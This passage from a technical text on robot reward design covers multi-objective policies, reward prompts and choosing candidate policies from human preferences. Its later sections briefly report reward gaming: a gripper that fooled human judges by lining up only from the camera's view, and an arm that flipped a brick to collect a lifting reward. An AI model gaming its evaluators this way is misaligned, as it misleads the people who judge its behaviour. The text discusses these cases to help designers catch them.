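Gait parameters suit walking, but many trade-offs have no such natural parameter to adjust. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the reward terms separate, so each policy has a separate return for each objective. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the trade-off front, or Pareto front. Moving from one of them to another improves one objective only by worsening another.

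In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained policies that cover many of these trade-offs for a simulated humanoid and a two-legged robot. Both had to copy recorded movements. Six of the seven objectives measure how closely different aspects of the motion match the recording, and the seventh rewards smoothness. For each training run, the program draws seven random weights that add up to 1, gives them to the policy as inputs and uses them to calculate the reward.

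Some random weightings could make falling the best option. Alegre and colleagues therefore include the same survival bonus in all seven objectives. Because the weights always add up to 1, the robot gets the full bonus under any weighting.

A dance that looked steady in simulation made the real robot's joints shake, and raising the smoothness weight reduced the shaking without retraining. A double pirouette needed a higher velocity weight at the start, so that the robot could build up speed, and a higher smoothness weight at the end. Finding these weights took about a day of experiments on the robot.

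The researchers also trained a second policy to choose the weights, rewarding it when the movement was hard to distinguish from the recordings. This reduced the simulated humanoid's average joint error from 10.02 degrees with equal weights to 9.55 degrees.

Training the adjustable policy took about five days. A policy trained with fixed, equal weights learned faster and earned a higher total reward under those weights. Alegre and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap. They also sampled 8,192 weightings and found that none of the resulting behaviours dominated another. This is a weak test of quality, because a behaviour passes if it is even slightly better than each rival on any one of the seven objectives.

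### Trade-offs that no weights can select

Adjusting reward weights can fail to produce some good compromises. Suppose a robot has three possible gaits, each rated from 0 to 10 for speed and quietness, and the designer gives speed a weight of w and quietness a weight of 1 − w.

| Gait | Speed | Quietness | Score, w = 0.2 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 2 | 3.6 | **6** | **8.4** |
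| Jog | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Creep | 2 | 10 | **8.4** | **6** | 3.6 |

No gait dominates the jog, since the sprint is louder and the creep is slower. Yet the jog doesn't score highest for any value of w. The point (6, 6), halfway between the sprint and the creep, beats the jog on both counts. Its score is always the average of the scores for the sprint and the creep, so at least one of them scores as high as (6, 6) and higher than the jog.

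On a graph of speed against quietness, the jog lies below the straight line from the sprint to the creep, so the front bends inward there. If the jog were rated 7 on both, it would lie above the line and score highest for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

Alegre and colleagues define their front as the policies that score best under some weighting, which would leave out the jog. They note that fronts in robot control typically bend outward. One reason is that a policy can choose at random between sprinting and creeping at the start of each run, for an average score of (6, 6). But someone who wants a fairly quick, fairly quiet robot would be unhappy with one that is very loud in half its runs. As with the two routes discussed earlier, setting a minimum works better. The jog is the fastest gait with a quietness of at least 4.

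### Prompting a policy with a new reward

If a policy takes reward weights as inputs, the designer still has to choose the reward terms before training. With forward-backward representations, the designer can train the policy without any particular task and write a reward afterwards. A short calculation then turns the reward into an input for the policy, called a prompt.

As with the occupancy measures described earlier, a program that could predict a policy's visits to each state could work out its return for any reward. But a robot has far too many states to list, so the program learns a compressed prediction:

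discounted future visits to state s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

F and B are neural networks that each output a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. F, the forward part, depends on the current state s, the action a and the prompt z. B, the backward part, gives every state that the robot might reach a code. ρ(s′) is how common that state is in the stored training data. Multiplying the visits by a reward r and adding them up gives

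return ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = average of r(s′) × B(s′) over the stored states

Only z_r depends on the reward. During training, the policy receives many different prompts z and learns to choose actions that make F(s, a, z) · z large. Using z_r as the prompt therefore makes the policy optimise for the new reward.

Suppose each code has two numbers. The first is +1 if the robot is moving and −1 if it is still, and the second is +1 if its arm is raised and −1 if it is lowered. The stored data contains one state for each combination. A reward of 1 for a raised arm applies to two of the four states, with codes (−1, +1) and (+1, +1). Multiplying the codes by their rewards and averaging over all four states gives a prompt of (0, 0.5), which specifies a raised arm but not whether the robot moves. Adding a reward of 1 for moving changes the prompt to (0.5, 0.5). Real codes are much longer,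 and their numbers don't have such simple meanings.

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this method on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Rewards for body speed, wrist height and pelvis height made the robot walk, raise its arms, sit and crouch, all with the same policy. When the researchers added the rewards for walking backwards and raising the arms, the robot did both at once.

The calculation uses a random sample of stored states, so repeating it can give a different prompt. Repeating it for one arm-raising reward produced several distinct behaviours, which a designer could treat as candidates. But a few samples for another reward led to very poor performance in simulation, so each prompt needs testing before the robot uses it.

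Simulated tests also show a loss of performance. On reward tasks, the policy meant for the real robot scored 221.9 on average, 26% below the 299.3 scored by a version that had full information about the robot's state and trained in a simulator without random variation. For copying movements, the loss was only 2.5%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their sparse rewards, which are less forgiving of small errors. Neither version was a specialist trained for one reward. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulated humanoid that was competitive with methods trained for specific tasks.

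Prompts can also give imprecise control over where the robot goes. In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a depth camera so that a reward written for flat ground would also work on rough terrain. They found that a humanoid controlled by prompts alone could drift off course or step in place in front of an obstacle, so they added separate inputs for heading and speed, much like the commands in *Walk These Ways*.

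### Comparing the costs

| | Gait parameters | Reward weights | Reward prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before training | The parameters and their ranges | The reward terms | What the backward network can measure, and the example movements |
| One more variant | Change a number, or train a selector for minutes | Change the weights | Write a reward and average over stored states |
| Training the adjustable policy | A few hours on one graphics card (Bellegarda and Ijspeert) | Five days on one card (Alegre and colleagues) | About ten hours on eight data-centre cards (Wang and colleagues) |
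| Loss compared with a less flexible policy | 1 to 8 points out of 100 in speed tracking on flat ground | Lower total reward under equal weights | 26% on reward tasks, against a version with full information |

The losses are not directly comparable, because each comes from a different robot, task and baseline.

An adjustable policy saves time only if the designer tries enough settings. If a policy with fixed weights took a day to train, five of them would take as long as the five-day adjustable one. A designer who expects to try dozens of weightings would benefit, but one who starts from a published reward that nearly works may not. A reasonable compromise is to find a good setting with the adjustable policy and then train a fixed-weight policy for that setting. The designer would have to watch the new policy too, since its gait may differ.

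### Faults that no setting can fix

Adjusting the weights after training can't add a term that the designer left out of the reward. For example, none of AMOR's seven objectives measures how loudly the feet land. Raising the smoothness weight might make the steps quieter, but it would also make the robot follow the recording less closely. The designer also can't adjust terms separately if they are grouped into one objective. The smoothness objective combines torque, joint acceleration and changes in the actions in fixed proportions, so a designer can't ask for lower torque alone.

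Changing a weight also cannot fix a reward term that measures the wrong thing. The robot arm described earlier earned its lifting reward by flipping the brick over. A higher weight would have encouraged more flipping, and a weight of zero would have removed the reward for lifting it. The faults of the training simulator also affect every setting, although some settings may be affected less, as the smoother dance was.

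Reward prompts have the same problem with missing measurements. Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Jacobian Steer* that BFM-Zero's backward network receives only the state of the robot's own body. A designer can write a reward for opening a door, but the network gives the same code to two states that differ only in whether the door is open, so the prompt can't specify an open door.

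One solution is to add the measurements and train again. In *I-BFM*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) included the position of a box and its contact with the hands. In simulation, their humanoid succeeded in 94% of attempts to carry the box, 75% of attempts to push it and 70% of attempts to kick it. But much of the reward design remained, because they had to write separate rewards for stages such as lifting, carrying and lowering the box, and rules for switching between them.

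A policy may have a skill even when a measurement is missing. Swaminathan and colleagues kept BFM-Zero unchanged and searched for sequences of prompts that would produce the contacts they wanted, testing each in simulation. With retries, the search succeeded in all 30 runs on three tasks: crossing a hurdle, lifting a shutter and passing under it, and opening a door while carrying a cube. For each task, they had to define a sequence of physical effects, such as both palms under the shutter, and revise the definitions when the robot found an unintended solution, which took less than five hours per task.

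## Choosing among the candidates

A designer with several candidate policies first discards any that fail the task metric. They then watch videos of the rest in the same situations, with measurements alongside, and either pick one or use their choices to train a better one. Before running the final policy on a robot, they test it under conditions they didn't use to choose it.

### How many candidates to train

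Suppose each candidate has a 20% chance of suiting the designer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n candidates is suitable is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

With eight candidates, the chance of finding a suitable one is 83%. But the candidates usually come from the same reward and simulator, so they can share a flaw. For example, a reward with no term for noise may produce eight loud gaits. If there is a 30% chance that all the candidates have the same disqualifying flaw, the chance of finding a suitable one falls to 0.7 × 0.83, or 58%.

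| Candidates | No shared flaw | 30% chance of a shared flaw | Training at 3 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% | 3 hours |
| 2 | 36% | 25% | 6 hours |
| 4 | 59% | 41% | 12 hours |
| 8 | 83% | 58% | 1 day |
| 16 | 97% | 68% | 2 days |
| 32 | 99.9% | 70% | 4 days |

Generating 16 candidates instead of eight takes another day and raises the chance of success only from 58% to 68%. With a single reward, that chance can't exceed 70%, however many candidates are generated. Two batches of four with differently written rewards take as long as one batch of eight, and the chance of success is 66% instead of 58% if each reward has an independent 30% chance of a flaw. The designer can also look at the first four candidates before writing the second reward.

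Training one candidate at a time and stopping at the first suitable one would take 5.3 runs on average, with a limit of eight runs. This would save about eight hours, but it isn't possible with methods that train all the policies together to keep them different.

The 20% and 30% are invented, and the calculation assumes that the candidates differ in behaviour. Eight copies of one gait have the same 20% chance of including a suitable one as a single candidate does. Hedayatian and colleagues trained 32 policies separately and got barely more than one distinct behaviour.

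### What to put in front of the designer

Ranking four clips compares six pairs at once, so it gives more information than choosing between two. In the simulations in *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026), users ranked four behaviours at a time. The method samples many promising behaviours, sorts them into as many clusters as there are places on the screen, and shows the centre of each cluster. This keeps the options visibly different, which matters because people rank similar motions inconsistently. A designer with 32 policies could use the same procedure to decide which four to watch first.

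The candidates should start from the same position and face the same pushes and terrain, or one may look better only because it had an easier run. Two good gaits may look alike on flat ground, so most footage won't help people choose between them. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) presents a method for finding situations in which two agents would act differently and showing those to people. In its user studies, people compared agents more successfully with this method than with a separate summary of each agent. For a walking robot, the difference might appear at a kerb or a sharp turn, and the searches for revealing environments described earlier could help to find such situations.

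Video alone leaves out a lot of information about a robot's behaviour. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 12 people compared clips of a robot arm moving cans. One participant missed a small collision between a can and the table, and the clips did not show contact force. Participants took about 26 seconds per pair, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". At that speed, comparing all 28 pairs of eight candidates would take about 12 minutes, while a knock-out tournament of seven comparisons would take about three minutes.

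Lyu and colleagues then built an interface with buttons that jump to collisions and other key moments, and charts of the measurement on which each run was most unusual. In a test, 42 people each judged 105 pairs. Those who used the new interface were more consistent than those who watched plain video, but took longer. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, because a chart that draws attention to speed could lead someone to choose the faster arm every time.

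Leaving information out of the display can change which candidate people prefer. *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (2023) describes a study in which people judged simulated robots moving among pedestrians. When the display showed collisions, a robot tuned from people's preferences was among the best liked in all four scenes. When people ranked the same paths without seeing collisions, it was no longer the favourite in two of the scenes. The first test used ratings and the second a ranking, so the missing collisions may not explain the whole difference.

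A sensible approach is to judge style from video and use measurements to assess torque, contact forces and falls. The designer should set limits on those measurements before watching the videos, because it is tempting to make an exception for an attractive gait.

### Comparing groups of behaviours

An adjustable policy can produce hundreds of behaviours, far too many to compare in pairs. In *Interactive Reward Tuning*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues use a policy that takes reward weights as inputs. Their program records the policy's behaviour under many weightings and draws a map on which similar behaviours are close together. The designer selects a cluster and sees sample videos, the weights that produced them, and charts of the robot's joints and rewards over time.

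In one example, a simulated two-legged walker has to do the splits. The reward has four terms: the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. In one large cluster of behaviours, the reward put too much weight on straightness, so the walker kept its body straight and fell over. In a second cluster, the walker attempted the splits. The user noticed that some of these attempts ended with the torso on the ground or the legs bent, and used joint measurements to filter them out instead of watching every video.

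Shi and colleagues tested the approach only on simulated users, who had to find one target among 200 random points on a map. After 15 questions, these users reached 95% or 97% of the best possible score, depending on how the simulation modelled their mistakes. With pairwise comparisons, they reached 93% or 90%. The researchers assumed that distance on the map matched the user's preferences exactly, which favours a method built around the map. A real map could place a trot next to a pace even if the user likes one much more than the other.

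Some of the same researchers later tested a related interface on people. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) recruited ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. Each trained a simulated one-legged robot for 21 minutes by comparing pairs of clips and for another 21 minutes by comparing groups.

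| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the trained policies | 648 | 1,043 |
| Sessions with the better policy | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Participants also gave 86.7% more preferences with groups, but a single choice between a group of five clips and a group of eight counts as eight preferences, so the figure isn't a direct measure of effort saved. The difference in reward was not statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more useful but harder to use, and Kompatscher and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 200 behaviours per round. The researchers told participants what the robot should do so that mistakes could be counted. The study therefore doesn't show how well the interface helps people find a style they personally like.

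The error rates also matter when the designer is just picking one candidate. If a designer gets 12.8% of comparisons wrong, the best of eight candidates has only a 66% chance of winning a three-round knock-out. Most mistakes probably occur between candidates of similar quality, so many of them will make little difference to the result. Repeating a close comparison takes less than a minute.

### Learning a reward from the choices

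The designer can pick a candidate that is good enough or, if none is, use their choices among the candidates to help train a new policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people choose between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and trained a neural network to predict a reward from the choices. The agent then learned from that reward, and people judged new clips of its behaviour. People needed to give feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

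OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. Making them took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same task, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

The method needs a model of how people choose, usually the Bradley-Terry formula. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of two clips under the current reward, the probability that the person prefers A is

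P(A) = exp(R(A)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) )

Two behaviours with equal returns each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one return is higher by 1, that behaviour's chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. After each choice, the program adjusts the reward to make that choice more probable.

Suppose the reward has a weight of 2 on foot height and −1 on noise, both measured from 0 to 1.

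| Gait | Foot height | Noise | Return | Predicted chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 57% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 43% |

The designer chooses B. For each weight, the update is

new weight = old weight + step size × (1 − P(B)) × (B's measurement − A's measurement)

With a step size of 1, the weight on foot height becomes 2 − 0.57 × 0.4 = 1.77, and the weight on noise becomes −1 − 0.57 × 0.5 = −1.29. The predicted chance of choosing B rises to 48%, and a second identical choice would raise it to 54%. Both weights changed, although the designer may have cared only about noise. If the two gaits had lifted their feet equally high, only the noise weight would have changed.

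The formula depends only on the difference between two returns, so adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the predicted choices if the clips are equally long. But as the earlier falling example showed, a constant can determine whether a robot gains by ending its run early. Someone still has to set that constant when training a walking robot on a learned reward.

The choice of clips also matters, because a reward learned only from comparisons between competent gaits contains little information about falls. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that learned reward models for robots predict rewards that are too high because they are trained mostly on successful behaviour. In one of their videos, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it was told to avoid, yet all three models they tested predicted high rewards. Kompatscher and colleagues warn that if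 people compare only standing with lying on the ground, the robot learns to stand still. The clips should therefore include failures and clumsy attempts as well as the finalists.

### Giving people real alternatives to compare

People can't express a preference for a style that none of the clips show. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted simulated robot hands to move more like human ones. They first trained ten policies per task, with an extra term that encouraged each to act differently from the others. On the three tasks where they measured the effect, their diversity score rose from 53.0 to 58.7, from 53.8 to 57.3 and from 77.9 to 78.4. Success rates stayed about the same or improved.

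Five people then compared pairs of videos and chose the more human-like movement. They made 1,000 comparisons in each of four rounds. Each comparison took 10 to 20 seconds, for a total of 11 to 22 hours. The learned reward used only the joint positions and actions of the hands, so the same formula could apply to every task. Ding and colleagues added it to each task's own reward and continued training.

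| Comparison with the original policies | Preferred the new policy | Preferred the original | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% |
| After four rounds | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% |
| After four rounds, on new tasks | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% |

After four rounds, people usually preferred the new policies when they saw a clear difference, but about half the time they saw none. These were the same five people whose choices had trained the reward, so others might disagree. As style improved, average success on the 17 training tasks fell from 0.55 to 0.47.

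Hand-written penalties for torque and energy reduced average success on four of the tasks from 0.71 to 0.45, while the learned reward reduced it only to 0.69. This supports learning a style from choices when nobody can write a formula for it. The study provides less evidence about the value of diverse policies, because Ding and colleagues did not repeat the preference training without the diversity term.

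### Asking about what the designer left out

In the example with foot height and noise, the designer's choice didn't reveal which of the two mattered. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, present a method that aims its questions at the features a person has neglected. It starts from demonstrations of the task and a list of features that might matter:

1. The program uses patterns in the demonstrations to identify features that the person handled inconsistently. A language model identifies those that are irrelevant to the task.
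2. The program keeps what it has learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it has learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero.
3. It asks the person to choose between two motions, selecting the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. These pairs tend to differ in the neglected features.
4. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

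Merker and colleagues tried the first three steps on a robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. The arm had to stay away from a stove and a cat, and avoid pointing the blade at the cat. The list of features also included three that didn't matter, the distances to a mug, a toy brick and a Rubik's cube. In each test, the demonstrations neglected one of the three important features.

After ten questions, the new method's top-ranked motions kept away from the stove and the cat and pointed the knife away from the cat, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected. Under a standard method, which treated the demonstrations as equally reliable on every feature, the top-ranked motions carried the knife closer to the cat or the stove if the demonstrations had neglected it. The standard method did as well as the new one when the neglected feature was the blade's direction. The available motions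 varied widely in direction, so almost any question would have revealed something about it.

In a separate study, 12 people answered questions about a simulated arm carrying coffee. Targeting the questions and naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward, and doing both worked best. Naming the feature lowered participants' workload ratings from about 25 to 17 out of 100. However, Merker and colleagues had told the program which feature was missing. In simulations where the program had to find the neglected features itself, the method beat the standard one by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten.

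When only one feature was missing, the simulated results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers focused on that feature contained no information about how to balance it against the others. The method also can't generate questions about features that aren't on its list. To apply the same idea by hand, a designer can list the features the reward omits, then compare two candidates that differ mainly in one of them.

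Very informative questions can be discouraging to answer. Dennler and colleagues explain that a program that chooses questions only for their information tends to offer options it rates equally. As its estimate of the user's preferences improves, these options score close to zero for the user, who sees poor behaviour even though the program is learning. In simulations, their own method showed users better behaviour throughout. With four features, it learned preferences less accurately than the purely informative method (0.88 against 0.93 out of 1), but with 32 features it was more accurate (0.52 against 0.37).

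### Candidates that only look right

The gripper that fooled human judges comes from the same OpenAI work as the backflip. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it only lined up its gripper with the object from the camera's viewpoint. The people comparing the clips rewarded this, so training reinforced it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

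A second camera angle would also help, and requires only more rendering and a few more seconds of watching per clip. An AI judge is a less reliable safeguard. Tian and colleagues' three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%.

Training on people's choices creates more opportunities for this kind of deception than picking from a finished set. Policies made without the designer's judgments can fool the designer only by accident, but training on the designer's approval can keep changing a policy until its behaviour looks right from the camera's position. A designer who learns a reward from choices therefore needs to inspect the new policy as carefully as the original candidates.

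A candidate can also be good in every clip and fail elsewhere. Many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' experiment worked only when food and water were close together, and a designer who judged the agents only in that layout would have seen nothing wrong. To catch such failures, the designer can keep some terrains, loads and pushes out of the comparison and test the winner on them afterwards. This takes little computing time compared with training, but all the candidates may fail, and then the designer has to run another round of training.

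A designer who picks the candidate that looks best also tends to overestimate how good it is. Suppose the candidates' true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the designer's judgement adds random errors with the same standard deviation.

| Candidates | Apparent quality of the pick | True quality of the pick | True quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
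| 32 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

On average, half of the winner's apparent advantage is due to error. More candidates still lead to a better pick, but the designer overestimates its quality by more. Metoyer's search for gridworld rewards, described earlier, showed a similar effect with automatic scores.

Judging new clips of the two or three finalists without looking at the earlier scores gives a fairer estimate. At 26 seconds per pair, ten new comparisons take less than five minutes. They correct for a lucky run or a careless judgement, but they can't reveal faults that the camera doesn't show. To find those, the designer has to rely on measurements of force, torque and contact, and on a cautious first trial on the real robot.
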